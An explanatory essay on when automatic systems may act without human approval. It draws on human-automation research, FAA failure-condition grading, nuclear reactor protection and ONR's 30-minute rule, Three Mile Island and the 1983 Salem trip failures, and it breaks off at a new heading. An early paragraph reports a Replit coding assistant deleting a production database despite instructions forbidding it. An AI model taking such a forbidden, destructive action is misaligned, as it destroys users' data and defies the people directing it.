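# When automated systems may act without human approval: criteria from aviation, nuclear power and software agents

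## What it means for a machine to act without approval

Some automatic systems in aircraft, nuclear power stations and, more recently, computer programs act before any person has approved the particular action. An airliner's flight computers move its control surfaces. A reactor's protection system drops rods into the core. A software agent is a program built on a language model that chooses and carries out its own steps with tools such as a command line or a database. It changes files and sends requests to other computers. These actions are unsupervised in the narrow sense that nobody approved them first, though someone may still watch, veto or review them. Aviation and nuclear regulators have spent decades writing down when they will accept such actions, while rules for software agents are much newer.

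When a measurement such as pressure or neutron flux crosses a preset limit, a nuclear reactor's protection system releases the control rods without an operator's approval, and the chain reaction stops within seconds. Software agents can also act without approval. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists several recent failures, including one in which an assistant made by Replit, a company that sells AI coding tools, deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it.

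The two cases differ in the work that people did beforehand. The reactor's designers had to ask what would happen if the rods dropped when nothing was wrong, and the consequences are tolerable. The station stops producing electricity for a while, and so long as cooling continues, the core sits in a safe state, a condition in which it can stay without further harm. Rabanser and colleagues do not report what Replit had analysed, but the usual way of testing agents would not have shown how much harm a mistaken action could do. Developers mostly measure the share of tasks that an agent completes, which counts a formatting error and a deleted file as the same failure.

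### Approval, veto and review

A person can enter the process at three points. Under prior approval, the machine proposes an action and waits. Under a veto, it announces the action and goes ahead unless someone stops it within a set time. Under review afterwards, it acts and reports what it did, and the person then accepts the result or repairs it, so review protects only against harm that someone can still undo. If the person is asleep or busy, the action goes ahead under a veto but not under prior approval.

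These arrangements are adjacent levels on a scale that human-factors researchers have used for decades. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) includes the scale in a framework for deciding which functions to automate and how far. The scale has ten levels and goes back to work by Sheridan and William Verplank in 1978. At level 1 the computer offers no help, and at level 10 it acts while ignoring the human. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves. At level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto the action before acting, and at level 7 it acts and then always informs the person.

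The 2000 model also splits a task into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Designers can automate each to a different degree. A control-room alarm gathers information and does some of the analysis, but the operator still chooses the action. An automatic reactor shutdown covers all four functions. Critics have objected that the scale has only one dimension, so more automation always means less human control. The objection is fair, because a machine can act entirely by itself and still have a working stop button that a person can press.

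*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) sets out a similar scale for software. Its five levels are named after the user's role, in order: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. The paper treats autonomy as a design decision separate from capability, so a very capable agent has little autonomy if its developers make it consult the user before each step. It also separates autonomy from agency, which it defines partly by the tools an agent can use. An agent that can only call a calculator but may run unobserved in the background all day has high autonomy and low agency. An agent that has many tools but keeps asking for feedback has low autonomy and high agency.

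The calculator example suggests that removing a system's tools can limit harm even with no person in the loop, and that the amount of human approval is a poor measure of how dangerous a system is. Feng and colleagues also allow the "user" to be another AI system, so an agent's approver in their scheme may not be human.

### What approval costs

Approving an action takes longer than saying yes, because the person must first understand the situation. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper on process plants, describes operators who came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator summoned by an alarm has to act on minimal information. Two periods therefore matter. Available time runs from the first sign that action is needed to the last moment at which action still works. Override time is how long a person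 needs to notice a wrong automatic action, understand it and stop it. Some nuclear rules require designers to allow 30 minutes before relying on an operator, as the next section discusses.

Monitoring a machine also requires sustained attention. Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments from 1950 in which even highly motivated people could not watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happened on it. Making operators keep a log does not solve this problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

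Her deeper objection is that even a perfectly attentive person cannot check in real time that an automatic controller is following its rules. Engineers install the controller because it decides faster than a person, weighs more variables and applies more exact criteria, so the person can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. If the designers automated the decision because human judgement was inadequate, it is unclear whose judgement should prevail when the operator and the computer disagree. One remedy is to make the computer decide by methods and at a speed the operator can follow, but this gives up some of the benefit of automation. She also cited a 1980 study in which computer assistance made overall performance worse, because operators still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their workload.

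*Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, drawing on earlier work, defines complacency as monitoring an automated system less often than some norm requires, with performance failing as a result. Automation bias is the related tendency to make errors by relying on an imperfect decision aid, either missing what the aid missed or following it when it is wrong. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the experiments on both in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). They found that complacency appears when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. It affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice does not remove it. They also found that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias, and that it can affect teams as well as individuals, so adding a second reviewer may not prevent it.

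*Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* reports that people are more likely to be complacent with highly reliable systems. In one experiment it describes, people caught more failures when the automation was less reliable, but still fewer than people working manually.

Most of this evidence comes from laboratories, and *Understanding Is Key*, a field study of working signallers, only partly reproduced it. Signallers who intervened often differed from those who did not mainly in how well they understood the automation, rather than in how reliable they thought it was. Those who understood and trusted it more were more content to leave it unmonitored. That may be sensible rather than complacent, but it is evidence against assuming that people who understand a system better will check it more.

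Approving a bad proposal is very similar to following a wrong decision aid, so people who routinely approve requests are probably prone to the same error, although none of these studies involved approving a stream of requests from a coding agent. The approval rates for coding agents, discussed later, are relevant here. Prior approval probably protects well when requests are few and the person can understand each one, and less well as requests multiply.

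### How aviation grades the harm

If human approval is a limited safeguard, the decision to let a machine act without it has to depend more on how much harm the action can do. Civil aviation has the most explicit method for assessing that harm. The current US guidance for large aeroplanes is *System Design and Analysis* (2024), advisory circular 25.1309-1B from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). It describes one acceptable way to comply with the certification rule and has no legal force of its own.

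The FAA's unit of analysis is the "failure condition", an effect on the aeroplane or on people that one or more failures or errors cause or help to cause. Failure includes malfunction as well as loss of function, so the analysis covers a system that acts when it should not as well as one that fails to act when it should. The FAA grades each condition by its worst effects and then sets how often it may occur.

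| Class | Typical effects | Permitted frequency | Average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort | Probable | About 1 in 1,000 or less |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins, significantly more work for the crew, possibly injuries | Remote | About 1 in 100,000 or less |
| Hazardous | Large loss of margins, a crew too burdened to rely on, serious or fatal injury to a few people other than the flight crew | Extremely remote | About 1 in 10 million or less |
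| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aeroplane | Extremely improbable | About 1 in 1 billion or less |

Conditions with no effect on safety form a further class, which has no probability requirement, and manufacturers need not prove the figure for minor conditions by calculation. The average probability per flight hour is the number of times engineers expect the condition to occur over the life of all aeroplanes of the type, divided by the total hours those aeroplanes will fly. If 1,000 aeroplanes each fly 60,000 hours, the fleet flies 60 million hours. In that fleet, a major condition exactly at its limit would occur about 600 times, a hazardous one six times, and a catastrophic one 0.06 times, so the catastrophic condition would probably never occur.

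The International Federation of Airworthiness starts from a limit of less than one accident per 10 million hours from all of an aircraft's systems together. The calculation assumes that a typical large aircraft has 100 failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident, so each is allowed a hundredth of that rate, or less than one per billion hours. The method therefore depends on engineers being able to list the conditions, and it is hard to see how anyone could do that for a program that composes its own commands.

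The FAA regards meeting the numerical criteria as some evidence of compliance, but not necessarily enough. It accepts that exhaustive testing of complex, integrated systems may be impossible because nobody can determine all the states they might enter. Manufacturers may then use what it calls development assurance, a planned process for finding and correcting errors in requirements, design and implementation, applied more rigorously where the possible effects are worse.

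Rabanser and colleagues apply the same logic to software agents. Their safety score starts at 1 and subtracts the probability that an agent violates a constraint multiplied by the average severity of its violations, with weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1 for low, medium and high severity. The worst violation therefore counts four times as much as the mildest, whereas the permitted rate in the aviation table falls by a factor of a million between minor and catastrophic. The comparison is a little unfair, since they keep safety out of their overall reliability average so that it does not hide rare disasters. But their score still cannot serve the purpose of the aviation targets, because it gives four low-severity violations the same weight as one high-severity violation.

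### Systems that run the plant and systems that stop it

Nuclear engineering classifies automatic systems first by purpose and then by severity. Control systems keep power, temperature, pressure and water level near their targets by continually making small adjustments to rods, pumps and valves. Protection systems measure much the same quantities but act only when one crosses a limit, by shutting the reactor down or starting emergency cooling. An automatic step of this kind, whose only purpose is to bring the plant back from danger, is called a protective action. US regulations require designers to separate protection systems from control systems, so that if a control system fails, the protection system still meets its own requirements.

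The split exists because protection and control systems go wrong differently. A needless shutdown, known more generally as a nuisance activation, reduces output and puts some strain on equipment, whereas failing to shut down when necessary can destroy the core. Designers can therefore set a protection system to act on fairly weak evidence. A control system has no similarly safe direction in which to err, since too much water and too little are both harmful. Bainbridge pointed out that automatic control may also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it is beyond control.

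She concluded that shutdown should be automatic where stopping is simple and cheap. For failures that develop within a few seconds, as they can in a pressurised water reactor, a reliable automatic response is necessary whatever it costs. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the plant. An aircraft in the air is harder because it has no equivalent of dropping a reactor's control rods, and somebody or something has to stabilise it.

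Between those extremes, which actions to automate was debatable. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Issue 27* records a question from reviews of plant designs and emergency procedures about whether certain safety actions must be automatic or may be manual. The commission dealt with it under a broader item on criteria for operator actions, described in its 1978 task plans. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) also produced guidance on assigning functions in nuclear plants, after risk analyses and operating experience had shown that human error was one of the main contributors to possible accidents.

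A software agent looks more like a control system than a protection system. It does the job itself in many small steps, and stopping it midway through moving a database may leave the data in a worse state than finishing the move or never starting it. A separate program that can only block the agent's commands is closer to a protection system, though blocking a command by mistake does little harm only if the half-finished state is safe.

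### Three questions for the cases

Designers can best establish how bad a wrong action can be by building in a limit on the harm and then showing by analysis or test that it holds. This limit, called a bounded consequence, has to cover effects outside the system, on passengers, the public or another organisation's computers and data. An estimate of severity depends on its assumptions, and those about people need the most care.

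When a manufacturer's safety case relies on the crew, the FAA asks for three checks: that the system gives the warning, that the crew will recognise it, and that they can reasonably be expected to respond successfully and in time. It does not ask for a probability of crew error because it considers such figures infeasible at present. If the warning is recognisable and the workload is not excessive, the analysis may assume that the crew responds successfully. This is a large concession, because a mistaken assumption about override time directly affects the severity class. Assumptions of this type were central to the case of the Boeing 737 MAX.

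Redundancy, or having several channels for one function, helps little if one cause disables them all, so engineers also want diversity, or channels that differ from one another. The FAA defines a "single failure" to include any set of failures that the manufacturer cannot show to be independent, so two identical safeguards that share a design error count as one. Under its rules, no single failure may be catastrophic, however unlikely it is.

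Safeguards can also fail unnoticed long before they are needed. Where designers cannot eliminate a hidden failure that would contribute to a hazardous or catastrophic condition, the FAA accepts a limit on how long the failure can go undetected. The failure rate multiplied by the time between checks should not exceed one in a thousand. For example, a backup that fails once in 100,000 hours would need a check at least every 100 hours.

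## Automatic reactor shutdown and the 30-minute rule

In a pressurised water reactor, the most common type of power reactor, electromagnetic drives hold the control rods above the core while the plant runs. An automatic shutdown, called a reactor trip or scram, switches off the current to these drives. The rods then fall into the core and absorb enough neutrons to stop the chain reaction.

### From sensor to falling rod

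Engineers usually install three or four separate sensors for each important quantity, such as coolant pressure or neutron flux, and give each sensor its own wiring and power supply. Each of these channels sends a trip (shutdown) signal when its reading crosses a fixed limit. A logic circuit counts the signals and, in a common arrangement, trips the reactor when it receives them from any two of four channels.

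Voting guards against both missed trips and needless shutdowns. Suppose each channel has a 1 in 100 chance of failing to respond when it should, and failures are independent. Three of the four channels would have to fail together to prevent a trip, which has a chance of about 4 in a million. If each channel also has a 1 in 100 chance of giving a false signal, two must do so together to cause a needless shutdown, which has a chance of about 6 in 10,000. Letting any one channel trip the reactor would cut the chance of a missed trip to 1 in 100 million but raise the chance of a false one to about 4 in 100. These figures are illustrative, and they are far too optimistic if the channels share a fault.

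The logic normally exists in two copies, each controlling a large circuit breaker. The two breakers sit in series on the line that feeds the rod drives, so opening either one cuts the current. The drives then release the rods, which fall into the core under their own weight in two or three seconds. The trip fails only if both breakers stay closed, as happened at the Salem plant in 1983, which the next section describes.

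A loss of power shuts the reactor down just as opening a breaker does, because the rods stay up only while current flows. The sensor channels typically follow the same principle. A healthy channel sends a steady signal, and the logic treats the absence of that signal as a vote to trip, so a broken wire pushes the plant towards shutdown. A sensor stuck at a normal reading doesn't trigger this response, and operators can find the fault only by comparing the sensor with the other channels or by testing it.

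Boiling water reactors need a different mechanism because their rods enter from below, and gravity would pull them out of the core. Water stored under pressure drives the rods up. Valves hold this water back and open when they lose power.

After the rods drop, radioactive material in the fuel keeps producing heat, at first at about 6 or 7 per cent of the reactor's earlier power, or around 200 megawatts in a large plant. Water must keep flowing through the core to remove this heat, which in most existing plants eventually requires pumps and electricity. A power cut therefore stops the chain reaction but also makes cooling harder.

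### The US design criteria

US rules for these systems are in the Code of Federal Regulations' *General Design Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants*, which sets minimum requirements for water-cooled plants. Five of the criteria bear directly on automatic protection:

- Criterion 20 requires the protection system to start the necessary equipment automatically. It must keep the fuel within its limits during events that designers expect in the life of a plant, such as losing all outside power, and it must detect accidents and respond to them.
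- Under criterion 21, no single failure may disable the protection function, and taking one channel out of service must not normally reduce redundancy below the minimum. Operators must be able to test the system while the reactor runs.
- Criterion 22 covers independence. Natural events, maintenance, testing and accident conditions must not defeat the redundant channels together, and designers must use diversity "to the extent practical".
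- Criterion 23 requires the system to fail into a safe state if someone disconnects it, if it loses power or compressed air, or if it meets fire, water, radiation or other harsh conditions.
- Criterion 24 contains the separation of protection from control described in the previous section.

Criterion 20 is a requirement about the function, and it would apply however long an operator had to respond, in a slow accident as well as a fast one.

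Criterion 23 also allows designs that fail into some other state, if the designers can show it to be acceptable. They need this option because not all equipment has a safe position. A control rod is safest in the core, but a motor-driven pump cannot deliver water without power, whatever its setting. For cooling, the Code of Federal Regulations therefore requires two electricity supplies, one on the site and one from outside, each able to keep the core cool if the other has failed. Two physically independent circuits must bring in the outside power, and one of them must be available within a few seconds of an accident that drains coolant.

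The criteria count several failures that result from one occurrence as a single failure, much as the FAA does. But their introduction lists matters that the regulator had yet to settle, including the possibility of redundant parts of a protection system failing together for a systematic reason.

### Where the 30 minutes comes from

The UK regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), does use response time as a criterion for automation. It assesses plants against written principles, and its *Early initiation of safety systems* (November 2024) advises inspectors on two of them. Under principle ESS.8, safety systems should start automatically for fast-acting faults, typically those that need a response in less than 30 minutes, and should then work without human intervention. Where a person must eventually help, the licensee has to show under principle ESS.9 that the safety system can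 run unaided for long enough, which a supporting paragraph defines as approximately 30 minutes.

The rule therefore affects the size of equipment as well as its controls. A tank of emergency cooling water must hold enough to last until an operator can reasonably refill it or switch to another source. A plant whose tank ran out after ten minutes would not comply, even if its valves were automatic.

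The 30-minute figure is a design principle based on the premise that people are most likely to make mistakes just after something goes wrong, when they are under stress and facing many alarms without yet understanding the situation. ONR acknowledges that it did not derive the figure from a systematic analysis of how long operators need. That time would vary with the fault, the design of the plant and the support its operators have.

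A round number chosen this way will sometimes force designers to automate an action that a competent operator would have managed. But it is practical, because engineers must choose the size of tanks and pumps long before there is a control room in which to test operators, and a fixed period is harder to argue down than an estimate of human performance. ONR still expects designers to check the period later. It notes that training, procedures and the layout of controls also affect operators, and that available time may not be the main influence.

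The guidance also allows exceptions, such as counting on a crane driver to react to an alarm in much less than 30 minutes. The driver is already in control of the load, the possible faults are few and obvious, and the right response is always to stop the crane, which makes it safe. ONR will also consider a shorter time in other cases where the signal is unambiguous, there is little or nothing to decide and the operator can see at once that the action has worked. The 30 minutes is meant to allow time for diagnosis, and these conditions remove most of that work. In some chemical plants on nuclear sites the right response is to leave, and ONR accepts that this may also take less than 30 minutes.

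Licensees of existing plants that do not comply can make a case for early manual action, but they must show why automation is not reasonably practicable. The rule does not apply to estimates of overall risk, which use the most realistic times available, or to severe accidents beyond those the plant was built to withstand. For severe accidents, ONR advises considerable caution about relying on operators, because their only experience of them is likely to come from exercises and limited simulators.

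### The timeline with numbers

ONR divides the response to a fault into seven moments. The minutes in the table are invented for illustration. The two columns describe the same operators doing the same task, and differ only in how soon the plant can no longer be saved.

| Moment | Meaning | Slow fault | Fast fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| T0 | The plant needs the safety system | 0 | 0 |
| T1 | Operators receive an indication of the need | 2 | 2 |
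| Tp | Operators have diagnosed the fault and are ready to act | 14 | 14 |
| T2 | The analysis may start to count manual action | 32 | 32 |
| Tc | Operators have carried out the action, counting from T2 | 40 | 40 |
| T3 | Last moment at which the safety system can start and still succeed | 55 | 25 |
| T4 | The plant reaches a safe state if the system starts at T3 | 75 | 45 |

T2 is 30 minutes after T1, or equal to Tp if the operators need longer than that. The designer may rely on manual action if Tc comes before T3. In the slow fault, Tc comes 15 minutes before T3, so manual action is acceptable. There is a further margin of 18 minutes because the operators are probably ready at Tp, before the analysis counts them as ready at T2.

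In the fast fault, Tc comes 15 minutes after T3, so the rule requires the designer to automate the task even though the operators would probably save the plant. By the table's estimates, they would be ready at minute 14 and finish the eight-minute task at minute 22, three minutes before Tc. A second confusing alarm or a wrong first guess could easily use up those three minutes. ONR asks analysts to look for such cliff edges, where a small delay changes the outcome.

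Thirty minutes is the minimum time to allow for diagnosis. If the slow fault took 45 minutes to diagnose, Tp and T2 would both fall at minute 47 and Tc at minute 55. Manual action would then fail the test, because Tc has to come before T3. It would also fail if the operators had to send someone to a valve in another building, because ONR expects the analysis to allow the full 30 minutes for diagnosis in the control room and then add time for communication, travel and the task itself. A 20-minute walk would move Tc to minute 60.

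ONR applies the 30-minute period once, at the start of an event. A new alarm an hour later does not start another 30 minutes, but the licensee must still show that there is enough time for each later task.

### How other regulators treat the operator's time

The Western European Nuclear Regulators' Association (WENRA) also uses 30 minutes but, as ONR points out, counts them from the event that causes the fault rather than from when the operators learn of it. The two moments are almost the same for a sudden break in a large pipe, but if a slow leak takes 20 minutes to set off an alarm, WENRA's period would leave the operators ten minutes and ONR's would leave them the full 30. WENRA does allow earlier manual actions if the licensee justifies them, writes clear procedures and has crews practise them regularly in a full simulator.

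The IAEA's standards are less definite. Its design standard requires automatic action where the response must be "prompt and reliable", and permits manual action where there is enough time. It also requires an assessment of how an operator could make matters worse by misreading the situation or operating the equipment incorrectly. Its guidance on safety analysis gives minimum times of 30 minutes for actions in the control room and 60 minutes for actions elsewhere in the plant, but only as examples, and analysts must justify the minimum for each design.

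The NRC considered a time criterion but did not adopt one. *Item B-17*, the NRC's broader item on operator actions, dates from 1978, when existing plants still relied on operators to respond to certain faults. In a 1982 evaluation, NRC staff assumed that automatic safety controls fail about once in 10,000 demands, and that trained operators fail about once in 100 demands in the stressful early period and once in 1,000 later. On those assumptions, automation is 100 times more reliable at first but only ten times more reliable later, which is the same reasoning as ONR's.

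The staff estimated that new criteria would cost $72 million across 143 plants and spare the public 7,800 man-rem, a unit of total radiation dose across everyone exposed. On this basis they gave the issue medium priority. The estimated benefit looks low even on the staff's own assumptions. They attributed about 56,000 man-rem to operator error in the early period and assumed that half of the operators' early actions would become automatic. That should remove nearly half of the risk, but they counted an early saving of only 2,800 man-rem, or 5 per cent. They appear to have multiplied again by the 10 per cent share of early actions that operators performed, although the 56,000 man-rem already covered only operator error. The staff warned that a better analysis could change the result by a factor of ten to a hundred in either direction.

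The NRC closed the issue in 2000 without new requirements. Its staff concluded that four measures had dealt with the concern: better training, plant-specific simulators, symptom-based emergency procedures and a risk examination of every operating plant. The NRC largely chose to improve operators' performance instead of replacing them with automation, which is the main difference from the European approach.

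NRC's *Information Notice No. 97-78* (1997) warned that more US licensees were relying on operators to do what automatic systems had done, often without considering how people perform. The NRC's position was that manual action cannot substitute for automatic protection of a safety limit, except perhaps as a temporary measure that it did not expect to approve often. For response times, it used the 1984 edition of an industry standard, ANSI/ANS-58.8. The standard gives estimates of reasonable times, and licensees may use others if they have analysed human performance. It also limits the consequences of human error, which a time limit does not do, by permitting a safety-related manual action only where one mistaken manipulation would not take the plant outside its design requirements.

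One of the NRC's examples came from Salem Unit 2. After a leak, the plant's emergency cooling first draws on a storage tank and must switch to recirculating spilled water before the tank runs out. The approved design for this switch combined automatic valve movements with more than ten manual actions. In 1996 the licensee changed the procedure. The change gave operators less time to respond and in some cases interrupted the flow to the core. The licensee's analysis assumed crews had 11.3 minutes to make the switch after a small leak.

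NRC inspectors found too little evidence that crews could do this in the most demanding case, when one valve failed to close automatically. The plant's simulator could not reproduce that failure, so no crew had shown that it could cope. The analysis also left out plausible operator errors. These problems came to light because of a requirement for realistic evidence about each task. ONR's 30-minute rule might not have revealed them, because the switch comes well into some accidents.

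The NRC did accept additional manual steps in a system for taking samples after an accident. An operator mistake there would have a negligible effect on the accident, and operators had other ways to get samples. In both cases the NRC asked how much a human failure would matter before deciding how much evidence to demand.

### Three Mile Island and the limits on override

A plant can start every safety system on time and still suffer a severe accident if its operators turn one of them off. This happened at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. The pumps supplying water to the steam generators stopped, pressure in the reactor rose, and a relief valve opened to lower it. The reactor tripped within about ten seconds, and the control rods dropped as designed. But the relief valve failed to close when the pressure fell, and coolant escaped through it for more than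 two hours. A light on the control panel showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, but the operators took it to mean the valve was shut.

About two minutes after the accident began, falling pressure automatically started pumps that injected emergency cooling water. Within a few minutes the operators had sharply reduced the flow, because the water level was rising in the pressuriser, a tank that normally holds a cushion of steam to absorb changes in pressure, and they had been trained not to let it fill completely. But coolant was boiling elsewhere in the system and escaping through the open valve at the top of the tank, so the high level did not mean that the reactor had enough water. The core was eventually uncovered, and about half of it melted. The presidential commission concluded that the accident would have been relatively insignificant if the emergency cooling had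 stayed on.

The operators were following their training, and even a more attentive crew could not have read the valve's position from that light. They were also acting in the first few minutes, when operators are most likely to make mistakes, according to ONR's premise. The accident is good evidence that operators' ability to watch and intervene can make an automatic protective action less safe.

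Under ONR's principles, operators should be able to start a safety system's action but not negate a correct one. During the first 30 minutes, it should not be possible to disable or reduce a working safety system while the protection signal for it is still active. The same limit applies if the licensee wants operators to act early for commercial reasons. At Three Mile Island, the reactor pressure stayed low after the pumps started, so a design that followed these principles would probably have kept the water flowing.

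The objection is that automation also fails, and a person who cannot intervene can then only watch. The protection signal may come from faulty sensors, or the system may start but not deliver enough water. The accident also supports this objection, because the operators made two corrections that no automatic system would have made. About eight minutes in, an operator discovered that closed valves were blocking the backup water supply to the steam generators, and opened them. More than two hours later, the crew stopped the leak by closing another valve in line with the one that had stuck.

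ONR accepts much of the objection. If a safety system fails to start or performs badly, operators should be free to restore it or reach a safe state another way, even within the 30 minutes. They may also start a system by hand before its automatic signal arrives, as long as this does not impair the correct response overall. They need a direct indication that the system has been called on and that it has worked. WENRA similarly requires that the protection system not prevent operators from taking correct actions in an accident that the plant was built to withstand.

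The word "correct" is hard to apply here, because the operators at Three Mile Island thought their action was correct and the equipment could not judge it. ONR's practical test is whether the signal persists and the system is responding to it, so nobody has to decide who is right. The test does not address a false signal that keeps an unnecessary system running. An unnecessary trip does little harm beyond lost output. Injecting cold water when none is needed can do more harm, since it can overfill the reactor system and stress hot metal, but this is usually much less serious than an uncovered core. Blocking override is reasonable when needless protection does much less harm than missing protection, which is not the case for an automatic action that can itself cause a disaster.

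### Plants that need no human action to limit an accident

Designers can avoid much of the argument about override by building a plant that does not need operators to act in an accident and in which operators cannot easily make an accident worse. The NRC now has a legal category for such plants in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Commercial Nuclear Plants* (2026), usually called Part 53. The NRC published the final rule on 30 March 2026 (Nuclear News, *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule*, 2026), and it took effect on 29 April (Hogan Lovells, *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors*). Applicants can choose between Part 53 and the older licensing rules.

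Part 53 divides plants into two classes. A "self-reliant-mitigation facility" has to meet five criteria, set out in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Facility licensees for self-reliant-mitigation facilities*. Any other plant is an "interaction-dependent-mitigation facility". The criteria, in simpler words, are:

1. The plant meets its safety criteria without relying on human action to limit the effects of an accident.
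2. Risk assessments show that it can handle the events they analyse, again without relying on human action.
3. The analysis that divides functions between people and machines assigns no function required for safety to a human action that the safety case depends on.
4. The plant responds to those events only through features that plausible human errors cannot disable, whether the error is doing something wrong or failing to do something. Equipment failures must not plausibly leave these features in need of manual operation.
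5. The analysis finds no important human action that the plant needs for defence in depth, meaning several independent layers of protection.

The fourth criterion is the most relevant to Three Mile Island, where the emergency pumps could run automatically but a mistaken operator could still turn them down. A plant can satisfy it through inherent characteristics, for example if heat escapes by natural circulation with no valve for an operator to close. The plant can also use engineered protection against human failures, such as an interlock that blocks the wrong command. Natural circulation seems the stronger solution, because an interlock can fail or have a design error.

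The NRC decides whether a plant qualifies when it approves the operating licence. Its decision depends on which events the analysts considered and which human errors they thought credible, a weakness it shares with the FAA's list of failure conditions. However, a reactor can overheat in only a limited number of ways, and engineers can test many of them.

Existing rules require the NRC to license operators individually. At a plant that qualifies as self-reliant, "generally licensed reactor operators" replace them, as the law firm Perkins Coie explains. These operators work under a general licence. The company running the plant trains and examines them through NRC-approved programmes and reports their names to the NRC each year.

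The staffing plan also differs. At an interaction-dependent plant, the company must use human-factors analysis to show that it has enough operators, in the right positions, to maintain the plant's safety functions. At a self-reliant plant, *Defining, fulfilling, and maintaining the role of personnel in ensuring safe operations* in the Code of Federal Regulations requires enough operators to monitor fuelled reactors continually and to keep someone responsible for the plant at all times, but it sets no minimum number. Both classes of plant must have engineering expertise available to the people on shift for situations that their procedures and training don't cover.

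In both classes of plant, operators must also be able to start a shutdown immediately from wherever they are working. The safety case of a self-reliant plant does not rely on this ability, but the ability provides some protection against events that the analysts missed. Operators with a general licence must also be qualified to evaluate emergencies, send out maintenance staff and notify the authorities. In an emergency, one of them can approve a departure from the licence conditions if public safety immediately requires it and no adequate permitted action is apparent.

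Part 53 also permits load following, in which plants of both classes change their output automatically on instructions from outside. No person has to approve the change, but the Code of Federal Regulations' *Facility licensee requirements* says that a person or system on the site must be able to refuse an instruction immediately when it could threaten safe operation. This can be a licensed operator, an automatic control system, or a protection system set to act earlier than the normal safety limits require. During load following, the NRC also suspends a separate rule that a licensed person must monitor the plant while anyone operates other equipment that could affect its power.

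The Code of Federal Regulations' *Facility licensee requirements related to generally licensed reactor operators* obliges a company to keep its plant's design within the five criteria for self-reliance after the plant first qualifies. If an engineer later modified a cooling system so that someone had to open a valve during an accident, the plant would no longer qualify, even if its operators could open the valve reliably.

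## The Salem shutdown failures and the rules on common-cause failure

A reactor's protection system can detect a problem, send the shutdown signal on time and still fail to shut the reactor down. This happened twice in three days in February 1983 at Unit 1 of the Salem plant in New Jersey. Both times the two trip breakers stayed closed, and operators shut the reactor down by hand. Engineers call this an anticipated transient without scram, which means that the automatic trip fails after a disturbance that designers expect during the plant's life.

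### Two failures in three days

The NRC (1983) set out the timeline in a reply to Senator Joseph Biden. On the evening of 22 February, the reactor was at 20 per cent power after a refuelling outage. At 9:55 pm, part of the electrical supply failed while operators were switching it between transformers, a routine step. The plant lost a coolant pump and control of its main feedwater pump. A minute later, low water in one steam generator produced a trip signal. The control-room supervisor had seen the trouble and ordered a manual trip at about the same moment. The manual trip came 3.6 seconds after the automatic signal, and the rods dropped.

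Nobody noticed that the breakers had not responded to the automatic signal. The plant's computer had logged the time of each event, but the staff who reviewed the printout used it only to check the order. The automatic signal came first, so they assumed that it had tripped the reactor. No procedure required anyone to check the intervals between events. The station's assistant general manager approved a restart on the afternoon of 23 February.

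At 12:21 am on 25 February, with the reactor at 12 per cent power, low water in a steam generator produced another trip signal, and again neither breaker opened. The operators tripped the reactor by hand about 25 seconds later. Technicians found the fault within about two hours, but nobody yet knew that the breakers had also failed on 22 February. The NRC told other plants that day, in *Bulletin 83-01* (1983), that it could not establish whether the operator or the automatic signal had shut down the reactor on 22 February. The next day, NRC questions prompted another check of the printout, which showed that the breakers had opened only on the manual signal.

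The manual trip on 25 February is better evidence for relying on operators than the one on 22 February, because the operators had time to see that the automatic trip had failed. On 22 February they did not have time, and the supervisor was responding to the loss of feedwater and would have given the same order if the breakers had worked.

### The shared cause

The two breakers were the same Westinghouse model, and each had two devices that could open it, according to a later NRC analysis, *LER No. 272/83-011 and -012*. The undervoltage coil opens the breaker when the coil loses power, and the shunt coil opens it when energized. At Salem, the automatic signal went only to the undervoltage coils, while the manual switch operated both types. The undervoltage coils lost power as designed, but friction in the latches kept the breakers closed. The manual trips worked because they also energized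 the shunt coils. The automatic path was therefore fail-safe against a power cut or a broken wire, but not against friction in the latches.

Westinghouse had known about stiff latches for nine years. After a breaker stuck at the H. B. Robinson plant in 1973, the company advised its customers to clean these breakers and lubricate the latches lightly, at first every six months. Salem's owner, Public Service Electric and Gas, told the NRC that it had been unaware of this advice. The utility had manuals that recommended preventive maintenance, but it did none between installing the breakers in 1976 and January 1983.

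The January work followed a failure at Salem's Unit 2, where one breaker opened 25 minutes late. A Westinghouse representative who supervised the work did not know of the 1974 advice either, so nobody followed the lubrication instructions. All the breakers passed their tests afterwards, but the two in Unit 1 stuck the following month.

Single breakers had also failed at Connecticut Yankee, Prairie Island and St. Lucie, and at Salem Unit 2 in August 1982. None of these failures prevented an automatic shutdown, because the other breaker still worked. Salem's staff treated the failures there as repair jobs, replacing a coil after one and blaming dirt and corrosion for another. Each explanation may have been correct, but when two identical breakers have the same maintenance history, a fault in one is also a warning that the other may fail.

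The NRC proposed an $850,000 penalty, the largest up to that time according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fission Stories #106*. The agency concluded that weak management had contributed to the failures and was as significant as the failures. The commissioners allowed the plant to restart because they thought the underlying causes had been found and dealt with, but one of them, Victor Gilinsky, did not share that confidence.

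### What could have happened at full power

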